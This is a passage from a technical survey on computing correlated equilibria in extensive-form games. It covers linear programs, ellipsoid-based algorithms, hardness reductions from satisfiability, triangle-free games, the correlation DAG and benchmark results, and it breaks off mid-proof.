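Von Stengel and Forges prove that, in a two-player game with perfect recall and no chance moves, every solution of the program comes from some lottery over pairs of plans. The proof must rule out a conflict among three information sets. Let J be an information set of the second player that is connected to two information sets of the first player, I and I′, which lie on different branches but can both be reached under a single plan of the first player. The program fixes how the move at J is correlated with the move at I and with the move at I′, but it has no variable for all three moves at once, so the two requirements might conflict.

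Because the game has no chance moves, a play through I and J and a play through I′ and J must separate at a move by one of the players. That player is the second, since one of the first player's plans can reach both I and I′. If J came after that move, the second player would remember which way he had gone, and the two plays could not both pass through J. So J comes before the plays separate, and before both I and I′.

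The mediator can therefore draw moves from the top of the tree downwards. It draws the move at J first, then the moves at I and I′ separately, each conditional on the move at J. In general, when it draws a move at I, it has already drawn at most one sequence τ of the other player that is relevant to that move. It picks a with probability x(Ia, τ)/x(σ(I), τ), and the consistency constraints make these probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying these probabilities along the way recovers every x in the solution.

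The mediator can draw its recommendations one move at a time, without having to write out a distribution over whole plans. For the first driver in the example, it draws "drive on" with certainty and then "wait" with probability ¾. If it drew "wait" for her, it draws "wait" for the second driver with probability ½/¾ = ⅔. If it drew "go" for her, it always draws "wait" for him.

The argument fails if a hidden move by chance or a third player can separate the two plays. This is why the games with private chance moves in the next section are difficult. Cheval and colleagues list the threshold problem for EFCE as NP-complete for many players, even without chance moves.

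### Finding some EFCE with any number of players

Finding an EFCE, not necessarily the best one, takes polynomial time for any number of players, with or without chance moves. An EFCE always exists because every Nash equilibrium is one, but Nash equilibria are hard to find. The algorithm avoids computing one by adapting Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden's "ellipsoid against hope", a method for finding correlated equilibria in games with many players. It searches for a proof that no equilibrium exists, then uses the failed search to construct an equilibrium.

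For example, in one small game, a guard and an intruder each pick door A or door B without seeing the other's choice. The guard gets 1 if they pick the same door, the intruder gets 1 if they pick different doors, and the loser gets 0. Each player can deviate from a recommendation in two ways, by switching to B when recommended A or to A when recommended B.

Suppose we could give each temptation a non-negative weight so that, for every pair of doors, the weighted gains from giving in added up to at least 1. The weighted gains would then average at least 1 under any lottery over pairs of doors. So under every lottery, at least one temptation would have a positive average gain, and there would be no correlated equilibrium. We write g(A) and g(B) for the weights on the guard's temptations to leave A and B, and i(A) and i(B) for the intruder's.

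| Guard's door, intruder's door | Requirement on the weights |
|---|---|
| A, A | i(A) − g(A) ≥ 1 |
| B, B | i(B) − g(B) ≥ 1 |
| A, B | g(A) − i(B) ≥ 1 |
| B, A | g(B) − i(A) ≥ 1 |

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 4, so no such weights exist. This contradiction uses each requirement once, and giving each pair of doors the same probability, ¼, produces a correlated equilibrium. In general, by linear programming duality, whenever the requirements contradict one another, the proportions in which they are added to reach the contradiction are the probabilities of an equilibrium.

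A large game has one requirement for every combination of plans, which is far too many to list, but only one weight for every temptation. The ellipsoid method suits problems with few unknowns and many inequalities. It starts with a huge ellipsoid that would contain a solution if there were one and tests the weights at its centre. If these violate a requirement, it discards the part of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller one. After polynomially many steps, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, so the polynomially many requirements used by then cannot all be satisfied. A linear program of polynomial size then finds the proportions.

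Each step needs a quick way to find a violated requirement. Suppose that the centre has g(A) = 3 and g(B) = i(A) = i(B) = 1. If the guard picks A with probability ¼ and B with probability ¾, his weighted switches in the two directions balance, since ¼·3 = ¾·1, so his weighted gain from switching is 0 whatever the intruder does. The intruder's switches balance at ½ each. When both players randomise independently in this way, the weighted gains average 0, so at least one pair of doors falls short of 1 and violates its requirement.

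Papadimitriou and Roughgarden used the averaged requirement to cut the ellipsoid. In *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010), Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found an error in this step. An average can need many more digits than the original requirements, so the averages may all be satisfiable at once. In a symmetric game with three players and two actions each, the algorithm could not output an exact equilibrium, because the only equilibrium of the form it produces has irrational probabilities. A corrected version still finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in log(1/ε).

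Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, repaired the exact algorithm by making each cut with a single violated requirement. To find one, they fix the players' moves one at a time and never let the average weighted gain rise above 0. In the example, fixing the guard's door at A leaves the average at 0. Fixing the intruder's door at A then lowers it to 1 − 3 = −2, so the pair (A, A) violates its requirement. The resulting equilibrium mixes polynomially many combinations of pure strategies and has rational probabilities.

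### From tables to trees

The original method does not directly apply to game trees because it assumes that each player has only polynomially many pure strategies, while a player in a tree can have exponentially many (*Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, 2025).

Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel adapted it to EFCE in 2008. They expressed the obedience conditions with polynomially many constraints, using extra variables for play after disobedience, as in the linear program above. They showed how to construct a balanced lottery for each player, given any weights on these constraints. Each lottery has a short description because it consists of probabilities at each information set. The players randomise independently, so an algorithm can compute their expected payoffs by adding up the payoffs at the leaves, each multiplied by the probabilities on its path.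 Private chance moves and extra players only add factors to these products.

Huang and von Stengel's algorithm has the same numerical precision problem as the algorithm it builds on. Jiang and Leyton-Brown removed this problem by fixing the moves one information set at a time, which gives an exact EFCE in polynomial time.

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) gives a simpler version. It describes the search for an equilibrium as a zero-sum game between a Correlator, who picks a distribution over combinations of plans, and a Deviator, who picks a way for each player to disobey. The Correlator's payoff is the total amount the players lose by disobeying. An equilibrium is a Correlator strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least 0 against every choice of the Deviator.

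If the Correlator knew the Deviator's choice, it could reply with a strategy for each player that the deviation leaves unchanged, just as balanced switching leaves the guard's probabilities unchanged. This reply gives the Correlator a payoff of 0, and it is easy to compute because the deviations are linear in the probabilities of sequences. By the minimax theorem, a single mixture works against every deviation, and the ellipsoid method finds one that mixes polynomially many replies.

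The number of combinations in the mixture is at most N, the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of sequences. If two players each answer 30 yes-or-no questions, they have 61 sequences each, so N is 7,442, while there are about 10¹⁸ pairs of plans. The proven bound on the number of steps grows as N⁷, which is about 10²⁷ before the other factors are included. The result therefore establishes polynomial rather than exponential growth, but gives little indication of how long a practical computation would take.

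Players can also approach an EFCE by playing the game repeatedly and adjusting their strategies to reduce their regret, which is what they could have gained by deviating in past rounds. The error after T rounds is of order 1/√T, so cutting it by a factor of 100 takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

This approach does not extend to the best EFCE. The Correlator only needs a reply worth 0, which always exists. Farina and Pipis prove that computing the Correlator's best reply is NP-hard, using a reduction from satisfiability that also shows that choosing among equilibria is hard. In the job application game, always rejecting is an EFCE with a total payoff of 6, and the algorithm may return it even though another EFCE gives 10. Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest cutting the ellipsoid with combinations of plans that have high total payoffs. This could steer the algorithm towards better equilibria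 but does not guarantee how good they are.

Farina and Pipis's method also finds linear-deviation correlated equilibria, in which no player can gain by any linear deviation from the recommendations. Linear deviations include all those used to define EFCE. In an NFCE, players must also be unable to gain by nonlinear deviations, and it is still an open question whether an NFCE can be found in polynomial time.

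## Move-by-move recommendations when there are chance moves

Without chance moves, the linear program for the best EFCE is exact because its pair probabilities always come from a single lottery over plans. With a private chance move, they may not, even in a very small game.

### Two private bits

Chance draws two bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It shows one bit to the first player and the other to the second. Each player then answers 0 or 1 without seeing the other's answer. Both get 1 if their answers agree and 0 if they differ, except that these payoffs are swapped when both bits are 1. This is the CHSH game, which physicists use to test quantum entanglement.

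A plan fixes a player's answer to each bit, so the first player's plan consists of answers a₀ and a₁ to bits 0 and 1, and the second player's consists of b₀ and b₁. To win every time, the players need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. The three equalities make all four answers the same, which contradicts the last condition. So with any of the 16 pairs of plans, the players lose for at least one of the four combinations of bits and win with probability at most ¾. A lottery over pairs of plans cannot beat the best pair, so no mediator can do better than ¾. The players win with probability ¾ if they both always answer 0, which is an equilibrium.

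The linear program nevertheless reports a winning probability of 1, using these values:

| First player (rows), second player (columns) | Bit 0: answer 0 | Bit 0: answer 1 | Bit 1: answer 0 | Bit 1: answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0: answer 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Bit 0: answer 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Bit 1: answer 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Bit 1: answer 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

These numbers satisfy all the consistency constraints. In each row, the two entries for each of the second player's bits add up to ½, which is the probability that the first player gives that answer. The same holds for the columns, with the players' roles swapped. Only winning answers have positive probability, so no player can gain by disobeying.

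Each two-by-two block of the table describes a lottery that a mediator could run if the block's combination of bits were the only one, but no single lottery produces all four blocks. A player's recommendation can depend only on the bit that player sees, so the same a₀ must be paired with both b₀ and b₁.

If both players see both bits, they can win every time. Each player then has four information sets, one for each combination of bits, and the mediator can choose a winning pair of answers for each combination separately. The linear program also becomes exact, since it no longer has variables that pair an answer from one combination with an answer from another.

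### Satisfiability as a game

Von Stengel and Forges proved in 2008 that finding the EFCE with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in two-player games with chance moves. Their proof reduces satisfiability to a game. One version resembles the clause game used earlier for commitment with signals, but here chance picks only a clause, with equal probability. The first player sees the clause and names one of its three literals. The second player sees only which variable the literal contains and declares it true or false. Both get 1 if the declaration makes the literal true, and 0 otherwise. For m clauses, the tree has only 10m + 1 nodes.

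Each plan of the second player assigns true or false to every variable. Given such a plan, the first player can win at exactly the clauses that contain a true literal. The best pair of plans therefore wins with probability equal to the largest fraction of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. Because the players have the same payoffs, neither can gain by deviating from this pair, so it is an equilibrium. No lottery over pairs of plans does better, so the best EFCE wins with certainty exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

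With three variables, for example, eight clauses use all three, one for each way of choosing which variables to negate. Every assignment satisfies exactly seven of them, so in the best EFCE of the game with all eight clauses, the players win with probability ⅞.

The linear program's optimal value is 1 here too. In its solution, the first player names each literal of a clause with probability ⅓, each variable is true half the time, and the declaration always matches the literal named. The same solution works for every formula whose clauses each contain three different variables, so without further constraints the program's value does not distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

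The construction also shows that the best EFCE is hard to approximate. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above ⅞ of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied together. The value of the game is exactly the largest satisfiable fraction, so the same limit holds for the best EFCE, which rules out an FPTAS unless P = NP.

### Triangle-free games

The linear program is still exact in some games with private chance moves, and Farina and Sandholm give a condition that identifies many of them. As before, two information sets of different players are connected if some path from the root passes through both.

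A two-player game with perfect recall is triangle-free if it has no two distinct information sets I and I′ of one player and J and J′ of the other for which all of the following hold:

- The same sequence leads to I and to I′.
- The same sequence leads to J and to J′.
- I is connected to J, I is connected to J′, and I′ is connected to J′.

An algorithm can check this condition in polynomial time. The two-bit game violates it. Let I and I′ be the first player's information sets for bits 0 and 1, and J and J′ the second player's. Neither player has moved before, so the empty sequence leads to all four. Every combination of bits can occur, so all four pairs are connected, and three would be enough to violate the definition. When the bits are public, each information set is connected to only one of the other player's, so the game satisfies the condition.

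A game with a private chance move can still pass. In one of Farina and Sandholm's examples, chance tosses a coin, the first player sees the result and goes left or right, and the second player then goes left or right without seeing the coin or the first player's move. The forbidden pattern requires a second information set J′ for the second player, who has only one in this game.

No game with public chance moves contains the pattern either. If one did, a play through I and J and a play through I and J′ would split at some point.

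J and J′ must both come after the split. If one came before it, that set would lie on both plays, so one play would pass through both J and J′, and a longer sequence would lead to the later one. The player who owns J and J′ cannot have moved at the split, because different sequences would then lead to the two sets. So either chance or the owner of I moved there, and in both cases the owner of I would know afterwards which branch was taken. Since I lies on both plays, it must come before the branches part, so I comes before J′ on the play through I and J′.

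We now exchange the players and apply the argument to the same play through I and J′ and a play through I′ and J′. This gives the opposite order, with J′ before I. No play can have both orders, so the pattern cannot occur.

### From pair probabilities to a lottery

Triangle-freeness guarantees that the mediator can draw moves in a workable order. Any choice of one sequence per player defines a graph of the information sets to which the sequences lead, with a line between every two that are connected. In a triangle-free game, this graph cannot contain a chain of three lines, so each component is a star, with one information set in the centre and any number of others connected only to it. The mediator draws the move at the centre and then one at each outer set, conditional on the central move. Each new draw has to match the pair probabilities with only one earlier draw, which the consistency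 constraints always allow.

Farina and Sandholm write this procedure as a chain of scaled extensions. Each one takes an entry of the table that already has a value and splits it among the moves at one information set, in proportions that are free to vary. The remaining entries are sums of earlier ones. In the game with the coin, the program must fill in the second player's moves first. If it began with the first player's moves after heads and after tails, the second player's single information set would have to match both, which might be impossible.

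The two-bit game has this problem in every order because its graph is a square. Suppose the mediator uses the table above and draws b₀ = 0. It then draws a₀ = 0 and a₁ = 0, each conditional on b₀. The remaining answer, b₁, must equal a₀ and differ from a₁, which is impossible because both are 0.

The order of the draws also explains why the linear program is exact in triangle-free games. When an entry is split among the moves at an information set, the extreme choices give all of it to one move. The corners of the set of solutions therefore contain only zeros and ones, and each is a pair of plans. Every solution is a weighted average of corners, so it is a lottery over pairs of plans. Farina and Sandholm prove that the linear program describes exactly the possible lotteries if and only if every corner consists of zeros and ones. In the two-bit game the set of solutions has 24 corners. Sixteen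 are pairs of plans, and the other eight have entries of ½, like the table.

Triangle-freeness is sufficient for this but not necessary. If chance never drew 0 for both players, the two-bit game would still have three connected pairs, so it would not be triangle-free. But its graph would be a chain instead of a loop. The mediator could draw a₀, b₁, a₁ and b₀ in that order, matching each draw after the first to the previous one, and the players could win every time.

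### The correlation DAG

For games outside this class, *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that works on any game and is slow only when the players have a lot of private information. It treats the mediator as a single player moving down the game tree. At each step, the mediator chooses a move for every information set that play might have reached. The mediator also keeps a belief, which is the set of nodes where play could be given the moves chosen so far, and drops any nodes ruled out by what becomes common knowledge among the players. Different series of choices that lead to the same belief are merged, so the mediator's decision problem forms a directed acyclic graph, called the correlation DAG. A linear program then finds the best probabilities for the mediator's choices.

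In the two-bit game, the mediator chooses a₀ and a₁ together. Each of the four options leads to a different belief, so the mediator still knows both bits when it chooses b₀ and b₁. At most three of the four winning conditions can hold for any choice of a₀ and a₁, and the program finds the correct value of ¾.

The mediator has to choose recommendations for many information sets at once, and the number of combinations is exponential in the number of these sets. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the information complexity k, the largest number of private states, added up over all players, in any public state. A player's private state is what that player has seen and done so far. A public state is a smallest set of nodes for which it is always common knowledge whether play has reached it. In a poker game where two players each hold one of six cards and all bets are public, k is 12.

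The size of the graph also depends on the kind of equilibrium. In an EFCE, a player can ignore any recommendation, so the beliefs also contain nodes that play would reach after disobedience, labelled with the ignored recommendation. In NFCCE, the coarse version for whole games, a player can refuse only once, before play starts, so there is much less to record. In EFCCE, a player decides at each information set whether to follow the recommendation before seeing it, and the graph's size is between the other two.

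The last column below gives an upper bound on the size of each graph, omitting a factor polynomial in the size of the game. Here b is the largest number of moves at any player's node, and d is the depth of the tree.

| Equilibrium | Bound | b = 2, d = 10, k = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | (b + 1)ᵏ | 531,441 |
| EFCCE | (b + d − 2)ᵏ | 10¹² |
| EFCE | (bd)ᵏ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

If all the players' actions are public, as in poker, Zhang and colleagues improve the first two bounds to 3ᵏ and dᵏ. The bound for EFCE stays the same.

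A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) multiplied by a fixed power of the input size, for some function f. With two moves per node, the bound for NFCCE is 3ᵏ times a polynomial, which has this form. The bound for EFCE is (2d)ᵏ times a polynomial, which does not have this form because the depth d grows with the input. At k = 12, doubling the depth multiplies (2d)ᵏ by 4,096.

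Zhang and colleagues prove that, if FPT ≠ W[1] as is conjectured, a better graph would not remove the difference. In that case, no FPT algorithm can optimise a linear objective over the correlation plans for EFCE or EFCCE, even with two players and a constant number of moves per node. A correlation plan is a table of the probabilities that matter for the given kind of equilibrium.

Strictly, the theorem is about optimising over all correlation plans, whether or not the players would obey them. It would not apply to an algorithm that found the best EFCE without being able to do this. Zhang and colleagues know of no such algorithm.

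### How the algorithms perform

The experiments compare the correlation DAG with the linear program of von Stengel and Forges and with two versions of column generation. Column generation starts with a few correlated strategies in which one player follows a fixed plan and the other randomises. It finds the best equilibrium among mixtures of these strategies, then solves an integer program to find another strategy that would improve the result, and repeats until there is none. In the older, one-sided version, the same player always follows the fixed plan. In the new, two-sided version, either player can follow the fixed plan, and both can re-optimise against strategies already in the mixture.

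Each run had four processor threads, 64 GB of memory and a six-hour time limit. The table shows the time taken to compute the best EFCE in four of the two-player games.

| Game | Leaves | k | Linear program | One-sided columns | Two-sided columns | Correlation DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, three rounds | 191,916 | 12 | out of memory | over 6 hours | out of memory | 1 min 55 s |
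| Battleship, four rounds | 969,516 | 12 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | 57 min 12 s |
| Sheriff, three rounds of bargaining | 5,632 | 12 | 6.45 s | over 6 hours | over 6 hours | 2.46 s |
| Ride-sharing, three time steps | 4,096 | 44 | not valid | over 6 hours | 6 min 35 s | out of memory |

In this version of Battleship, each player has one small ship on a three-by-two grid. In Sheriff, a smuggler tries to bribe an inspector. In the ride-sharing game, two drivers on a road map compete to serve requests, and a company can recommend routes but not enforce them. The ride-sharing game is not triangle-free, so the linear program can overstate what the drivers can achieve.

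The DAG cannot handle the ride-sharing game, even though that game has less than 0.5% as many leaves as the larger Battleship game. The ride-sharing game has a k of 44, compared with 12 for Battleship. Since k is easy to compute beforehand, a solver can use it to choose between the DAG and column generation.

The DAG sizes in these games differ far less than the worst-case bounds do. In the three-round Battleship game, the DAG has about 1.06 million edges for NFCCE and 7.24 million for EFCE, about seven times as many. On a smaller ride-sharing map, the EFCE DAG is slightly smaller than the NFCCE DAG. The theorem does not imply that the gap appears in every game, and it mostly does not appear in these benchmarks.

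### The assumption behind the gap

The conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] concerns k-Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to one another. Checking every group of k points among n takes roughly nᵏ steps. Under the conjecture, no algorithm solves the problem in F(k)·nᶜ steps, for any computable function F and constant c. The conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP, since k-Clique would have a polynomial-time algorithm if P equaled NP.

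In 2022, Zhang and colleagues noted that the conjecture follows from the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH). OpenAI has since disproved ETH in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, dated 25 October 2026. According to Computational Complexity, its algorithm decides whether any formula with n variables and a fixed number of variables per clause is satisfiable, and counts the solutions, in time 2 to the power O(n·log log n/√(log n)), times a polynomial. The paper came with a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, of a slightly weaker bound.

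Other proofs followed quickly. Anthropic released its own, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler versions. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The gap between NFCCE and the other two concepts still holds if FPT ≠ W[1], which its proof assumes directly. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so refuting ETH removes the best-known argument for that conjecture but does not disprove it.

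*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains how ETH and FPT ≠ W[1] are related. A version of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class of problems contained in W[1]. OpenAI's algorithm is a single explicit procedure, so it refutes this version too, and FPT = M[1]. W[1] may still be larger. Researchers had also asked whether FPT ≠ W[1] implies ETH. Since ETH is false, a proof that it does would now show that FPT = W[1] and remove the evidence for the gap. The paper was written after the refutation and still assumes FPT ≠ W[1].

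Stronger claims about cliques have lost their support or failed. ETH implied that k-Clique has no algorithm running in time f(k)·n^{o(k)}, but that lower bound no longer has a proof. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a paper titled *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*. The k-Clique hypothesis makes a precise claim about the exponent of n, so an algorithm with a somewhat smaller exponent refutes it. Such an algorithm is not FPT if its exponent still grows with k.

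The refutation also has no effect on solving games in practice. It multiplies the exponent by log log n/√(log n), which is still ¾ when n is 2⁶⁴, and the constant in front can cancel the gain. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's parameters that the version of the algorithm with the best bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The NP-hardness of finding the best EFCE does not depend on ETH.

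### Short proofs with many players

Cheval and colleagues prove that the threshold problem for EFCE is in NP for any number of players, with or without chance moves. Together with the hardness result, this makes the problem NP-complete. The same holds for NFCCE, EFCCE and the two agent-form concepts.

An equilibrium is a lottery over combinations of plans and can have exponentially many entries, which is too many for a short proof of "yes". The argument therefore replaces it with a lottery that has the same effect but few entries.

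The payoffs and the obedience conditions depend on only two kinds of probability from the lottery. The first is the probability, for each leaf, that the drawn plans lead there if everyone obeys. The second is the probability, for each leaf and each recommendation that a player might have ignored on the way there, that the drawn plans contain that recommendation while everyone else's moves lead towards the leaf. A path has at most d information sets with at most b moves each, so in a tree with Z leaves the number D of these probabilities is at most Z(1 + bd).

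Each combination of plans gives a list of D zeros and ones, and a lottery over combinations gives the weighted average of their lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in D dimensions is also a weighted average of at most D + 1 of those points. Some lottery over at most D + 1 combinations therefore gives the same D numbers as the original. Under this smaller lottery, the players get the same payoffs and have the same incentives to obey.

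In the two-bit game, eight numbers describe a lottery over the 16 pairs of plans: the four probabilities that a₀, a₁, b₀ and b₁ are 1, and the four probabilities that both players answer 1, one for each combination of bits. Every lottery is thus equivalent to one that uses at most nine of the pairs. If each player instead answers one of 30 yes-or-no questions, there are 30 + 30 + 900 = 960 numbers, so 961 pairs of plans are enough, out of more than 10¹⁸.

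A proof of "yes" is then a list of D + 1 combinations of plans. Each combination names one move for every information set, so the list has polynomial length. The checker solves a linear program to find weights for the combinations. This program includes the same extra variables for play after disobedience as the two-player program. If it has a solution that reaches the threshold, the answer is yes. The difficulty is finding the right combinations, since there are exponentially many possible lists.

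Cheval and colleagues add that one can also prove this indirectly by treating the mediator as an extra player that forgets some of what it has seen.

### A third player instead of chance

Von Stengel and Forges also proved that finding the best EFCE is NP-hard in games with three players and no chance moves. A third player can replace chance if she has a reason to choose unpredictably.

Suppose a third player in the two-bit game chooses both bits, shows each of the other two players one of them, and gets 1 whenever those two lose. She can ignore her recommendation and pick one of the four combinations uniformly at random. Whatever plans the other two follow, they lose for at least one combination, so her expected payoff is at least ¼, and an equilibrium must give her at least that much. The other two therefore win with probability at most ¾, as they did against chance.

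The mediator can reach this limit by drawing at random from the eight pairs of plans, out of 16, that lose for exactly one combination of bits. Each combination is the losing one for two of these pairs, so the third player wins with probability ¼ whatever she chooses and is willing to pick each combination equally often. The other two win ¾ of the time by obeying and would win ¼ of the time by giving the opposite answer.

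The same change works for the game about formulas. The third player picks the clause and gets 1 when the other two fail. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the mediator recommends it and the pair wins whichever clause the third player picks. If no assignment satisfies it, she can pick one of the m clauses at random and win with probability at least 1/m. The pair therefore wins with certainty in some EFCE exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the threshold problem is NP-hard.

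This result limits how far the correlation DAG can be improved. For games between two teams whose members share payoffs, an earlier algorithm's running time depends exponentially only on w, the largest number of joint private states in any one belief. Zhang and colleagues point out that w is 1 in every game without chance moves. A bound of the same kind for optimal correlation would give a polynomial-time algorithm for three-player games without chance, which would imply P = NP. Their own algorithm does run on three-player games, and they used it to compute the first optimal NFCCEs and EFCCEs for large ones.

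## Coarse and agent-form equilibria

In an EFCE, no player gains by disobeying a recommendation at any point and then choosing freely. If players had fewer ways to disobey, more distributions would count as equilibria, so the best one would be at least as good, and it might also be easier to find. Four weaker concepts each remove some of the ways to disobey, but they differ in whether this makes the best equilibrium easier to find.

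| Concept | When a player can refuse | What the player has heard by then | What the player may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | before play | nothing | follow any plan |
| EFCCE | at any information set | earlier recommendations, but not the one for this move | choose freely, without further recommendations |
| AFCE | at any information set | all recommendations up to and including this one | change this one move, then obey |
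| AFCCE | at any information set | earlier recommendations, but not the one for this move | change this one move, then obey |

NFCCE and EFCCE are the coarse versions of NFCE and EFCE. In a coarse version, players accept or refuse a recommendation before they hear it. In the agent-form concepts, a separate agent moves at each information set and cannot coordinate a change with the player's other agents.

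### Which concept contains which

*Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) introduces EFCCE and proves that every EFCE is an EFCCE and every EFCCE is an NFCCE. The first inclusion holds because a player who cannot gain by disobeying after any particular recommendation cannot gain on average by deciding to disobey before hearing it. The second holds because refusing before play starts amounts to refusing at whichever of the player's information sets play reaches first, where an EFCCE already rules out a gain.

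The game with one bridge shows how the optimum can rise along this chain. The best total payoff there is 10 for an NFCE, 10.5 for both an EFCE and an EFCCE, and 185/17 ≈ 10.88 for an NFCCE. The mediator in this NFCCE tells both drivers to wait with probability 10/17 and only the first to go with probability 5/17. With probability 2/17, it tells the first to cancel and has "go" ready for the second. If the first driver refuses in advance and always goes, she crashes in that last case, so she gets 105/17, the same as by obeying. The scheme is not an EFCCE because once she is at the bridge, she knows that the second driver will wait, so she would go.

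The agent-form concepts do not fit into this chain. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, state that every NFCCE is an AFCE, but Cheval and colleagues give a counterexample. Two players each choose "stop", "claim" or "yield" without seeing the other's choice. If either stops, both get 2. If both claim or both yield, they get nothing. If one claims and the other yields, they get 5 and 1 respectively.

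A mediator that picks one of the two disagreements by a fair coin toss gives each player 3 on average. A player who refuses in advance gets 2 by stopping, 2.5 by always claiming and 0.5 by always yielding, so the scheme is an NFCCE. But a player who hears "yield" knows that obeying gives 1 and stopping gives 2. The player gains by changing that single move, so the scheme is not an AFCE. An AFCE can recommend "yield" only when the other player is certain to stop. It therefore never has one player claim while the other yields, and the total payoff is at most 4 instead of 6.

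An AFCE need not be an NFCCE either. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which a single player chooses In or Out, and chooses again after In. Choosing Out at either point gives 0, and choosing In twice gives 1. Recommending Out both times is an AFCE, because changing either move alone still gives 0. It is not an NFCCE, because the player can get 1 by changing both moves.

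Whether every EFCE is an AFCE depends on whether a player keeps receiving recommendations after disobeying one. Cheval and colleagues attribute the inclusion to von Stengel and Forges, but Morrill and colleagues show that it fails under the usual definition, in which recommendations stop. In their counterexample, the first player secretly picks normal or better seats for herself and a partner, at no cost. The two players, who prefer different events, then each choose one of two events without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same event and have normal seats, the player who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. Better seats add 1 to each payoff. If they choose different events, both get nothing, whatever the seats.

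Suppose the mediator recommends normal seats and tosses a coin to choose the event. The first player then averages 1.5. If she upgrades and receives no further recommendations, she has to guess the event and averages at most 1.5, so she gains nothing by deviating. Under the rules of an AFCE, the mediator would still tell her the right event after she upgraded, so she would upgrade and average 2.5.

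Von Stengel told Morrill and colleagues that recommendations were meant to continue after disobedience, and under that definition every EFCE is an AFCE. The difference does not matter for optimisation, because the mediator can always recommend the same event after an upgrade, so that the recommendation carries no information. In any game, the mediator can similarly replace the recommendations with fixed moves at the information sets that a player's own plan rules out. This turns any EFCE into an AFCE with the same payoffs, so the best AFCE is at least as good as the best EFCE.

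### Smaller linear programs for the coarse concepts

With two players and no chance moves, the best NFCCE takes polynomial time to find. Celli and colleagues proved this by applying the ellipsoid method to a linear program that has a variable for every pair of plans but only polynomially many constraints. At each step, their algorithm finds the most useful pair of plans by trying every leaf in turn. Fixing the leaf where play ends also fixes the players' payoffs from obeying. The algorithm then only has to optimise how much each plan would deter the other player from refusing, which it can do for each player separately. With chance moves, a pair of plans can lead to several leaves, and the algorithm can no longer optimise the two plans separately.

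Farina and colleagues use the probabilities x(σ, τ) from the program for EFCE instead. Their programs for NFCCE, EFCCE and EFCE have the same variables for pairs of sequences and the same consistency constraints. Only the obedience conditions differ. Each program uses extra variables for play after disobedience, with one set for every situation in which a player can refuse:

- For NFCCE, one for each player.
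- For EFCCE, one for each information set.
- For EFCE, one for each move that the mediator might recommend.

In the game with 30 bridges, that makes 2, 61 and 150 sets of extra variables.

Farina and colleagues timed the programs on a machine with 64 cores and 512 GB of memory. Each entry in the table gives the running time and the highest total payoff. Goofspiel is a card game in which players bid for prizes.

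| Game | NFCCE | EFCCE | EFCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, three rounds | 1 min 55 s; 0 | 3 min 53 s; −1.5 | 12 min 43 s; −1.5 |
| Sheriff, four rounds of bargaining | 13 min 20 s; 28.57 | 1 h 34 min; 25 | 6 h 26 min; 25 |
| Goofspiel, six cards | 14 min 1 s; 21 | 42 min 26 s; 21 | 1 h 11 min; 21 |

The program for EFCCE often finds the same total as the one for EFCE in a fraction of the time. But in a small version of Sheriff, the total is 9.08 for EFCE, 9.57 for EFCCE and 13.64 for NFCCE. The earlier algorithms by Celli and colleagues did not finish any of the three games in the table within 24 hours.

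### Chance moves and a third player

These computational gains do not extend to games with private chance moves. In the game where chance picks a clause, one player names a literal and the other declares its variable true or false, the best pair of plans is an equilibrium under every concept, because both players have the same payoffs. Relaxing the obedience conditions therefore does not change the optimum, and finding it is as hard as before. The same holds when a third player who profits from the others' failures picks the clause. Farina and colleagues conclude that the threshold problem for EFCCE is NP-hard in both settings, as it is for NFCCE.

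Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an NFCCE with a total payoff within any polynomial factor of the best. The result holds for two-player games with chance and three-player games without chance.

The proof lets the first player leave before chance picks a clause. A version with simple numbers shows the idea. Leaving pays each player a tiny amount δ. Staying pays each of them 1 if the declaration makes the named literal true. Otherwise the first player loses m, the number of clauses, and the second gets nothing. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the players can stay and get a total of 2. If none does, every pair of plans fails for at least one clause, so the first player's average from staying is at most

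(m − 1)/m − m/m = −1/m.

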